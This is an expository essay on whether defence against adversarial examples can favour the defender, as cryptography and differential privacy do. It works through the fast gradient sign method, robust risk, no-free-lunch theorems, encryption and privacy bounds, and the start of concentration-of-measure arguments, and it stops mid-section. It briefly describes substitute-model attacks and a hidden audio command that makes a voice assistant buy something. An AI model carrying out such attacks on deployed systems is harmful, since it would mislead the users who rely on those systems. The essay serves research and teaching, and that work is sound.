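# Whether defence against adversarial examples is hopeless or can favour the defender, as cryptography and differential privacy do

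## The question and the terms needed to state it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research on the subject concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input, such as an image, and return one label from a fixed list. A learning algorithm fits the classifier to a training set, a collection of correctly labelled inputs. Around 2013, classifiers began to match people on several image benchmarks, and researchers found that tiny, calculated changes to an image could make the same classifiers fail.

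The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, and computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error, which is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images.

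Goodfellow and his co-authors named this attack the fast gradient sign method and explained why it works using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of *n* values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Each value changes by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with *n*. With 100,000 values and ε = 0.007, it is 700*m*. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

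The change to the input need not be small. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". He counts it as an adversarial example because he had looked for a context that would fool the model. An adversarial example also need not succeed in fooling the model; otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Researchers concentrate on small changes because most possible images have not been labelled, whereas a slightly altered image of a panda presumably still shows a panda and can keep its label. Goodfellow calls this setting a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most real attacks.

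### Perturbation sets and distances

A theorem about attacks needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. The perturbation set of an input *x*, written $U(x)$, contains every changed version of *x* that the attacker may submit. It is often a ball of radius γ around *x*:

$$U(x)=\{z:\|x-z\|\le\gamma\}.$$

Two ways of measuring the distance dominate the literature. For inputs with *n* coordinates they are

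$$\|x-z\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-z_i)^2},\qquad \|x-z\|_\infty=\max_i |x_i-z_i|.$$

The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate. An attacker who changes all *n* coordinates by ε moves the input by ε in ℓ∞ but by ε√*n* in ℓ2, so a radius means little unless the distance is specified.

Goodfellow's comparison on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, shows why the choice of norm matters. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 left it a 4 but moved the image 4.8 in ℓ2, while a 4 and a 9 from the collection were only 2.83 apart. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also be large enough to include a different digit. In ℓ∞, the noise measured 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. The preference for ℓ∞ is specific to images. For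 malware detection, Goodfellow would prefer a set of code changes that preserve what the program does.

### Standard risk and robust risk

Let *D* be the probability distribution from which ordinary inputs *x* and their labels *y* come, and let *h* be a classifier. Its standard risk is the probability of an error on an ordinary input:

$$R(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

Its robust risk, in the form that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, use, is

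$$R_U(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\Big].$$

The inner term equals 1 if any member of $U(x)$ gets the wrong label, so robust risk is the probability that, for an ordinary input $x$, $U(x)$ contains at least one such member. If the attacker can change nothing, $U(x)=\{x\}$ and the two risks are equal.

Experimenters rarely know the robust risk. They run a particular attack and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack may find errors that the first one missed, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. When Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, its error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That attack tries only one point in each perturbation set, so the robust risk over the whole set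 could have been 17.9% or higher.

Another problem with the formula is that it judges the classifier against the original label *y* even at the changed input *z*. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which compare the prediction at *z* with the prediction at *x*, with the true label of *x*, or with the true label of *z*. These can disagree badly. A classifier that answers "panda" to every image is perfectly robust by the first definition, because its prediction never changes. A flawless classifier incurs robust risk under the formula above wherever a perturbation set crosses a real boundary between classes, because the correct answer on the far side is no longer *y*. All three definitions agree if every member of $U(x)$ shares the true label of *x* and the classifier got *x* right. Diochnos and his co-authors prefer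 the comparison with the true label of *z*, because only that one guarantees that the classifier is wrong at *z*.

### The question of February 2017

In February 2017, Ian Goodfellow, who had coined the term "adversarial example", and Nicolas Papernot, a security researcher at Pennsylvania State University, published a blog post titled *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* They wrote that nobody yet knew whether defence was theoretically hopeless, like the search for a universal learning algorithm, or whether an optimal strategy would give the defender "the upper ground", as in cryptography and differential privacy.

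At the time, attackers had the advantage in practice. Most proposed defences worked poorly, and the better ones blocked some attacks but left the model open to others, which Goodfellow and Papernot compared to a game of whack-a-mole. They gave two reasons why defence was hard. First, finding an adversarial example means solving an optimisation problem that is non-convex for neural networks. Theorists have no good tools for describing the solutions to such problems, so they struggle to prove that a defence rules any of them out. Second, a defended model has to answer well on every possible input, whereas a model in ordinary use receives only a tiny fraction of them.

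In both cryptography and differential privacy, proofs rule out whole families of attack. The defender seems to have the advantage in cryptography because, under reasonable assumptions such as a correct implementation, a sender can reliably transmit a message that the attacker cannot decrypt. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about what a computation reveals of the individual records it uses. It holds whatever the adversary knows or can do, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

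The discouraging comparison was with physical conflict, where building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can withstand one. Goodfellow and Papernot also argued from the second law of thermodynamics that if defending means keeping entropy below some threshold, the defender eventually loses even without an enemy. This is the loosest of the analogies, because a classifier is a mathematical function and does not decay, and they gave no argument that what is true of cities also applies to functions.

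The remaining comparison, with the universal learning algorithm, rests on a theorem. It is the only place in the post where "hopeless" has an exact meaning.

### Wolpert's theorem and a case with four inputs

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what people now call the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning. It concerns error on inputs outside the training set. Let there be finitely many possible inputs and two labels, and let a learning algorithm *A* see a training set *S* that omits some of the inputs. Average its error on the unseen inputs over all possible ways in which the world might assign labels, giving each way equal weight. In the notation of Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, where $f^*$ is the true labelling and $\mathcal U$ the uniform distribution over labellings,

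$$\mathbb{E}_{f^*\sim\,\mathcal U}\big[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12$$

for every algorithm *A*. No method beats a coin toss, and none does worse. Cross-validation, the practice of choosing whichever method predicts held-out data best, does no better on this average than choosing the method that predicts it worst.

A case with four inputs shows why. The inputs are 1, 2, 8 and 9, and each has a true label of A or B, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. The learner sees the labels of 1, 2 and 8 and must predict the label of 9. If it sees AAB, the full labelling could be AABA or AABB, so either prediction is right for one of the two. The same holds for each of the eight patterns the learner might see, so any prediction rule is right for exactly 8 of the 16 labellings.

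If we also assume that inputs at distance 1 or less share a label, then inputs 1 and 2 must have the same label, and so must 8 and 9. Only four labellings remain (AAAA, AABB, BBAA and BBBB), and the rules no longer perform equally well.

| Rule for predicting the label of 9 | Right among all 16 labellings | Right among the 4 that respect closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the label of 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Answer the opposite of the label of 8 | 8 | 0 |
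| Always answer A | 8 | 2 |
| Copy the label of 1 | 8 | 2 |

The assumption determines the fourth label. It would not determine the label of an unseen input at 5, which has no neighbour close enough for the assumption to apply. The assumption can also be false. If inputs up to distance 6 had to have the same label, then the inputs at 2 and 8 would have the same label, which contradicts the observed labels A, A, B.

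Goodfellow and Papernot used this way around the theorem themselves. Calling a slightly altered image of a panda an adversarial example assumes that the alteration left the true class unchanged. That assumption is incompatible with averaging uniformly over all labellings, so the theorem in its usual form no longer applies and does not by itself show that defence is hopeless.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorem's uniform average amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, since under it no number of observations bears on the next label. They defend a weaker statement that needs no average: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In this sense, no learning algorithm is universal. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody should read the theorem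 as a claim that all problems are equally likely. But he warns that showing the real world is non-uniform does not justify any particular algorithm; one must also show that the algorithm suits the way the world departs from uniformity. For a defender, this means that assuming close inputs share a label helps only if that is true of the data at the chosen radius and the learning algorithm uses it.

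### A no-free-lunch theorem for attacks

A few months before the blog post, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) had proved their own result under the same name in *SoK*. It concerns hypothesis classes, the sets of classifiers that learning algorithms can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. One measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each classifier in a class assigns label B to numbers above some threshold and A to numbers below it. The class can give any single number either label, but it can't label 1 as B and 2 as A, so its VC dimension is 1.

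Papernot and his co-authors describe an attack as a switch of distribution. Ordinary inputs come from *D*; with probability *q* an attacker is present, and inputs come from another distribution *Ḋ* of the attacker's making. Let *L* be the lowest expected loss (the average penalty for errors) that any classifier in the class *H* achieves on *D*. They call an attack α-effective if even the classifier in *H* that copes best with *Ḋ* has a loss of *L* + α there. Against such an attack every classifier in *H*, and every random mixture of them, has an overall loss of at least

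$$q(L+\alpha)+(1-q)L = L+q\alpha .$$

If *L* = 0.02, α = 0.3 and an attacker is present one time in ten, the loss cannot fall below 0.05. More training data will not lower this bound, because it already applies to the best classifier in the class.

In a second theorem, the defender moves to a richer class *H′*, meaning a larger class whose best classifier has a loss at least β lower on any distribution where that much improvement is possible. Some classifier in *H′* then has a loss of at most *L* + *q*α − β. With β = 0.015, the bound in the example drops from 0.05 to 0.035. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that one classifier achieves the reduction on both *D* and *Ḋ*, whereas the definition of a richer class provides a classifier for each distribution separately. The conclusion holds if a single classifier in *H′* achieves the reduction on both.

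Neither theorem settles whether defence is possible. The lower bound assumes an effective attack but does not establish when one exists. The upper bound assumes that the attacker keeps using an attack built for the old class; an attacker who finds one that is effective against *H′* restores the lower bound. Both also assume ample data. Goodfellow and Papernot stress limited data in their summary of the result, but it enters only in the discussion. A richer class needs more examples to avoid overfitting (fitting accidents of the training set), so a defender with a fixed data set must trade resistance against precision. Papernot and his co-authors deny, however, that accuracy and robustness conflict in principle, since nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right on every possible input.

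### Bounded attackers, one-way functions and differential privacy

The supremum in the formula for robust risk means that the attacker is assumed to find a bad point in $U(x)$ whenever one exists, however much computation the search takes. Cryptographers usually require security only against a computationally bounded adversary, which can run only randomised algorithms whose running time is at most a polynomial in *k*, a number such as the key length that sets the size of the problem. Most of cryptography depends on such an adversary being unable to find certain things that exist.

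One-way functions express the gap in its simplest form. A function *f* is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it, but every polynomial-time randomised algorithm *A* fails to invert it on typical outputs:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(A(f(x)))=f(x)\big]\le \mathrm{negl}(k),$$

where *x* is a random string of length *k* and negl(*k*) stands for a quantity that eventually falls below 1/*k*^*c* for every constant *c*. Multiplication of two large primes is a common candidate for ordinary computers: the product takes an instant, and recovering the factors appears infeasible. An inverse always exists, and an attacker with unlimited time would find it by trying everything. That one-way functions exist is an assumption, and a proof of it would also prove P ≠ NP.

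Differential privacy does without limits on computation. Let *T* and *T′* be two databases that differ in one record. A randomised algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(T)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(T')\in S]+\delta .$$

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the size of a perturbation. Small values of ε and δ mean that the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record.

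The inequality limits what a spy can learn. Suppose the spy reads the output and declares the record present whenever the output falls in *S*. Write P_FA for the chance of a false alarm and P_MD for the chance of missing a record that is there. Substituting these into the definition gives a bound that appears in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025):

$$e^{\varepsilon}P_{\mathrm{FA}}+P_{\mathrm{MD}}\ge 1-\delta .$$

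With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a spy who keeps false alarms down to 5% misses the record at least 94% of the time, regardless of computing power.

### What "hopeless" could mean

With these terms in place, the question of 2017 comes apart into three, and the answers need not agree.

**Does a robust classifier exist?** One exists if some function has a low $R_U$ for the given data and perturbation sets. None exists if the true classes lie too close together, or if almost every input must lie near an error for any classifier that makes some ordinary errors. No amount of data or computing power can change that.

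**Can a learning algorithm find a robust model with a feasible amount of data and computation?** Goodfellow and his co-authors noted in 2014 that a neural network with enough units can represent any function to any desired accuracy, including one that resists adversarial examples, but that this does not guarantee training will find it. The search may require more examples or computation than is available.

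**Can a real attacker find the adversarial examples that remain?** Replace the supremum by an actual algorithm *A*, which takes a classifier and a labelled input and returns some member of $U(x)$. The risk that this attacker inflicts is

$$R_A(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(A(h,x,y))\neq y\big]\le R_U(h).$$

A classifier could have a robust risk near 1 and still be safe in practice if $R_A(h)$ were small for every computationally bounded *A*. An encrypted message is safe in the same way, since the attacker cannot find the key that opens it, even though that key exists.

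## What gives defenders the advantage in cryptography and privacy

Goodfellow and Papernot group cryptography with differential privacy, but the two work differently. Ordinary encryption protects a message because the attacker lacks the time to find the key. Differential privacy protects a record because the published output contains too little information about it, so more time would not help the attacker. A defender of a classifier could hope for either kind of protection, and each has its own conditions.

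### A secret key and a widening gap in cost

The sender and the receiver of an encrypted message share a key, a random string of bits. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the whole algorithm and lacks only the key, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The attacker's crudest method is then to try every key.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker with a million machines, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through, after nearly 400 times the present age of the universe.

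If the user adds one bit to a 128-bit key, the user has to store one more bit, and the attacker has to search twice as long. In AES, a widely used cipher, a 128-bit key requires 10 rounds of scrambling and a 256-bit key requires 14, so the longer key gives the user about 40% more work but multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸. Faster computers even help the defender, because if all machines become a thousand times faster, ten more bits restore the attacker's old search time.

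This arithmetic covers only exhaustive search. A cleverer attack might exploit some structure in the cipher, and nobody has proved that AES is immune to such attacks.

The linear classifier that Goodfellow and his co-authors used to explain adversarial examples also has a size parameter, the number *n* of input values, but increasing it favours the attacker. The attacker only has to read the signs of the *n* weights to know whether to raise or lower each value. Changing every value by ε in this way shifts the classifier's sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average magnitude of the weights. A higher-resolution image requires more computation from the defender and gives the attacker more values to change. The defender keeps up only if the margin by which the classifier gets ordinary inputs right grows as fast as *n*.

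### An exact definition of a break

Cryptographers define a break through a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them chosen by a fair coin, and guesses which one it was. A scheme with key length *k* is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{the guess is right}]\le \tfrac12+\mathrm{negl}(k).$$

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced definitions of this kind in the 1980s. They are so strict that an attacker who guessed right 51% of the time, however long the key, would break the scheme, even without reading a full message. An attacker who can try 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ keys finds the right one with probability 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 3 in 10²¹. By comparison, the digit classifier that Goodfellow and his co-authors trained on adversarial examples still failed 17.9% of the time.

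The standard is so strict that a cipher can fail it and still be useful. Schneier (2020), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, notes that academics call a cipher broken when any attack beats exhaustive search, even though breaking it in practice may still be much harder than breaking into the computer that runs it.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a form of encryption that is secure even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Its key is completely random, as long as the message and never reused. To encrypt a message made of letters, the sender moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a separate random number of places, starting again at A after Z.

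Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QZB. If the shifts were 18, 21 and 9, the message was YES. If they were 3, 25 and 3, it was NAY. Every three-letter message corresponds to exactly one of the 26³ = 17,576 equally likely keys, so for every message *m* and every ciphertext *c*

$$\Pr[c\mid m]=\frac{1}{17{,}576}.$$

The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing except the length. Trying all the keys produces every possible message, with no sign of which one is real.

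In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Each key turns an intercepted text back into one message, so with fewer keys than messages an eavesdropper could rule some messages out. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore already share a gigabyte of random key. Ordinary encryption instead protects long messages with a short key. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key and keep the one that yields readable text, so the scheme is secure only if that search has no feasible shortcut.

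The pad is also vulnerable to an attack that resembles an adversarial example. An attacker who correctly guesses that QZB stands for YES can add the difference between NAY and YES, letter by letter, and send FVH instead. The receiver reverses the shifts of 18, 21 and 9 and reads NAY. Perfect secrecy does not prevent the attacker from altering the input to produce a chosen wrong output, even without knowing the key.

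Cryptographers prevent tampering with an authentication tag, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match. Authentication is a closer comparison for classifiers than encryption is, because the attacker wants to get an altered input accepted, not to read a secret. Authentication works because every legitimate sender holds the key. The light that reaches a car's camera from a road sign carries no tag, although researchers have built artificial tasks in which the inputs do carry signatures.

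### The unproved assumption behind ordinary encryption

Most cryptography needs one-way functions, which exist only if P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

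Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is less sure about the timing. In November AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture, and he wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP might follow the next day or in a year. He was 96% confident that P ≠ NP.

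Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography. P ≠ NP means that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of certain problems, while a one-way function must be hard to invert on typical outputs. As Fortnow notes, P ≠ NP could hold even if solvers work well on all the problems people care about. Likewise, if finding an adversarial example is hard only in the worst case, an attacker may still find one for almost every photograph.

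Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis fails. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed it in 1999, and many other hardness results depended on it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables so as to satisfy a list of constraints on three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

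$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent eventually grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, but only slightly. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97*n* for a million variables. The algorithm's running time is also far from polynomial, so it doesn't rule out P ≠ NP or one-way functions. The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%.

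### The joint statement of 5 December 2026

A few weeks later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing the software would not remove them. The companies had told the US government, but they did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. They wrote that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

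US agencies had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, describing them as affecting some systems in current use without posing an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people in a post to assume that the problem affects anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His advice is a precaution and does not establish which scheme has the weakness.

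The joint statement is evidence that at least one hardness assumption behind deployed cryptography was weaker than its users thought, but it doesn't show how much weaker. There could be an attack that reduces a search from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, which would be a serious mathematical discovery but would still take the million machines above 40,000 years. There could also be a polynomial-time attack, which would make the scheme insecure even with longer keys.

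One-way functions may still exist even if the statement is true. A general method for inverting functions would also break the post-quantum standards, which need one-way functions, and the companies report that those standards are unaffected. The one-time pad and differential privacy are unaffected because neither depends on any computation being hard.

In a separate result of 30 November, Anthropic's model Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Eddy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*. Both standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that the attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems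 and that it does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, denies that the foundations of the field are crumbling. She bases confidence in a scheme on how well it has withstood determined attack, and wants designers to choose parameters large enough to leave a safety margin against better attacks by AI.

Defenders can respond to these discoveries because they have another advantage, which is that the designer of a cryptosystem chooses the problem the attacker must solve. If factoring becomes too easy, designers can switch to lattice problems, and users can still send the same messages. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness by the ability to switch algorithms, not by faith in any one of them. Switching is possible, though it takes years and does not protect old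 traffic, which the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting to decrypt later. The designer of a system that reads road signs cannot switch to a problem that is harder for the attacker, because the system must still read road signs.

### Randomised response

Privacy researchers protect data by adding random noise. The simplest example is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In a common version, each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

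Someone whose true answer is yes then says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, and so do the probabilities of saying no. The procedure is therefore differentially private with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0.

Suppose that 10% of people have cheated on their taxes. Before the survey, an observer who knows only this gives any one person a 10% chance of being a cheat. If the person answers yes, the chance rises to

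$$\frac{0.1\times 0.75}{0.1\times 0.75+0.9\times 0.25}=25\%.$$

Even an observer with unlimited computing power can learn no more than this, because the answer contains no further information. The person can always attribute a yes to the coin. The coin tosses must stay secret, so privacy, like encryption, depends on randomness that the attacker cannot see.

The researcher can still estimate the share of people in the group who have cheated. If that share is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. When 3,000 of 10,000 people say yes, the researcher solves for *p* and gets 10%. The noise raises the standard error of this estimate to 0.92 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for a survey in which everyone tells the truth. To match the truthful survey's precision, the researcher would have to ask about nine times as many people.

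### From an impossibility to a budget

Before differential privacy, many database owners hoped to answer questions about groups accurately while keeping individual records secret. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that too many accurate answers reveal almost the whole database.

In their model, the database contains one secret bit for each of *n* people. The attacker names a group and asks how many of its members have a bit of 1. The curator, who holds the data, may falsify each answer by up to *E*. Suppose first that the attacker can ask about every possible group. The attacker then picks any database whose counts are all within *E* of the answers. At least one exists, because the real database meets this condition.

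This guess gets at most 4*E* bits wrong. For the group of people whose real bit is 0 but whose guessed bit is 1, the real count is 0, so the curator's answer was at most *E*. The guessed count is the size of the group, and it lies within *E* of the answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people have a real bit of 1 but a guessed bit of 0. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100 in every answer, the attacker recovers at least 96% of the bits.

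That attack requires 2ⁿ questions, which is infeasible for any sizeable database. Dinur and Nissim also found a feasible attack that works if the errors are much smaller than √*n*. The attacker asks on the order of *n*(log *n*)² random questions and uses a standard optimisation method to recover nearly every bit. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time therefore does not protect a curator who answers that many questions that accurately.

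The theorem showed that certain goals can't all be fully met together, and later work gave up part of each. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, in which the curator chooses how much leakage to tolerate, ε, and adds enough noise to stay within that limit. One person's data changes a count by at most 1, so to release a single count the curator can add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at *t* is proportional to e^(−ε|*t*|). Changing the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit differential privacy sets.

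The leaks from separate answers add up, so ε works as a budget, and the curator has to stop answering when it runs out. With ε = 1 for a single question, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the curator divides the same budget equally among 100 questions, each gets ε = 0.01 and the standard deviation rises to 141, which makes a true count of 1,000 barely usable. More refined accounting reduces the noise if the curator accepts a small δ, but by Dinur and Nissim's theorem, no accounting makes unlimited accurate answers safe.

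Training a model with differential privacy protects the records in its training set, and Goodfellow and Papernot called this a bright spot in the field. It does not by itself make the model's predictions correct on altered inputs. Researchers later applied the same mathematics to that problem, deriving robustness certificates by treating the pixels of an image as the records of a database.

### How well the conditions fit a classifier

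The table lists the conditions that help defenders in cryptography and privacy, alongside the position of someone defending an ordinary image classifier.

| Condition | Encryption | Differential privacy | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret the attacker lacks | The key | The random noise | Often none |
| A cost gap the defender can widen | Yes, if the hardness assumption holds | Not needed | No counterpart to key length |
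| A problem the defender can choose | Yes | Partly, since the curator chooses which questions to answer | No |
| An exact, accepted definition of failure | Yes | Yes, given ε and δ | The perturbation set is in dispute |
| Freedom to refuse | The receiver can reject a bad tag | The curator can stop answering | Usually costly |

Hiding a classifier's weights protects it less than hiding a key protects a cipher. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an attacker who sends inputs to the hidden model, collects its labels and trains a substitute to imitate it. The attacker then computes adversarial examples for the substitute, and very often the hidden model gets them wrong too. With a good cipher, seeing many messages and their encryptions does not help an attacker with feasible computing power build a working substitute for the key.

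A secret also affects the order in which the attacker and defender move. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Most research on defences assumes that the defender moves first by publishing a model, which the attacker then studies. A cryptographer also publishes the algorithm first, but each user then draws a fresh key that the attacker never sees, a second move that has no equivalent for a classifier with nothing secret.

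Disagreement about the perturbation set is a more basic problem, because without an agreed set there is no agreed meaning of security. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

- The attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no human can detect.
- The attacker receives a random input and may change it visibly, provided that the content survives.
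- The attacker may submit anything that would not make a human suspicious.
- The attacker may submit anything with the required content, such as a program that still works as malware.
- The attacker may submit anything at all.

Most papers on defences studied something close to the first case, using a small distance as a proxy for what people can notice. Gilmer and colleagues objected that most of these papers addressed no specific security concern, and gave examples in which the attacker can make much larger changes. In one, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will not mind as long as they can follow the fight. A proof that covers pixel changes of 0.007 gives no protection against changes this large.

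They also looked for cases in which the attacker does need to avoid suspicion, and found them harder to construct. For example, an advertisement might contain a hidden command that tells a voice assistant to buy something. Hiding the command makes sense only if a person is listening and the device does not confirm the order aloud, because a spoken confirmation would reveal the order anyway.

Their criticism does not invalidate the mathematics of small perturbations. A classifier that fails when an attacker may change each pixel slightly will also fail when the attacker has more options, so impossibility results for a small set of allowed changes also hold for any larger set that contains it, though positive results may not. Cryptographic definitions have gaps too, as the forged NAY illustrates. Cryptographers fixed that one by adding a second exact definition, for forgery, but nobody has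 an exact definition of when a photograph's content survives a change.

The last row of the table concerns refusal. A receiver who rejects every message with an invalid tag loses almost nothing, because honest senders attach valid tags. A classifier can also reject inputs that look unusual, but unaltered photographs often look unusual too, and a self-driving car must still act when its classifier gives no answer. Refusal is more practical where a person can take over, as in the screening of medical scans.

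### What each resemblance would mean for defenders

If defence worked like ordinary encryption, a classifier could be safe despite a high robust risk, because no attacker could feasibly find its errors. Defenders would need a source of computational hardness, which ordinary training does not obviously supply, and the classifier would be secure only while the underlying hardness assumption held. If that assumption failed, they would have to rebuild the classifier on a different assumption, much as governments and companies are now replacing their encryption.

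Attackers would also look for a way around the classifier. Schneier observes that they mostly bypass cryptography, because the software around it is much weaker, and he expects the same for machine learning. An intruder who can swap the labels "gun" and "turtle" inside a system does not need adversarial examples. He still thinks strong cryptography is worth having, because it forces a spy agency to break into computers one at a time instead of decrypting everyone's traffic in bulk. He thinks attacks on models scale less well than attacks on ciphers but potentially better than breaking into individual computers. A robust classifier would remove that advantage of scale.

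If defence resembled differential privacy, the guarantee would hold against every attacker and cover all changes up to a stated size, but defenders would lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. An impossibility theorem might then only establish how much accuracy they must lose, so it would not settle the matter, just as Dinur and Nissim's did not end research on private data. The loss could still be too large. A classifier that gives every input the same label is stable but useless, as is a private database that returns only noise. Whether a defence was practical would depend on how much accuracy it lost for each increase in the size of the changes covered.

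## Theorems that adversarial examples must exist

In 2018, several groups proved theorems that come close to showing that no robust classifier exists. The theorems apply to every classifier if the data meet certain conditions. They rely on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set of non-negligible probability. So if a classifier's errors have non-negligible probability, nearly every input is close to an error.

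### The argument for Gaussian data

The argument is simplest for artificial inputs with *d* coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let *E* be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let *p* be the probability that an input falls in *E*. Let $E_r$ be the set of inputs within ℓ2 distance *r* of *E*. An attacker can turn any of these inputs into an error with a change of size at most *r*, so the probability of $E_r$ is the robust risk at that radius.

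The size of $E_r$ depends on the shape of *E*. Suppose the defender could put all the errors at one end of the first coordinate, so that the classifier errs only when $x_1 > 2.33$. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 one time in a hundred, so *p* is 1%. An attacker can reach an error from half of all inputs (those with a positive $x_1$) by raising $x_1$ by 2.33, and from 99% of them (those with $x_1$ above −2.33) by raising it by 4.65.

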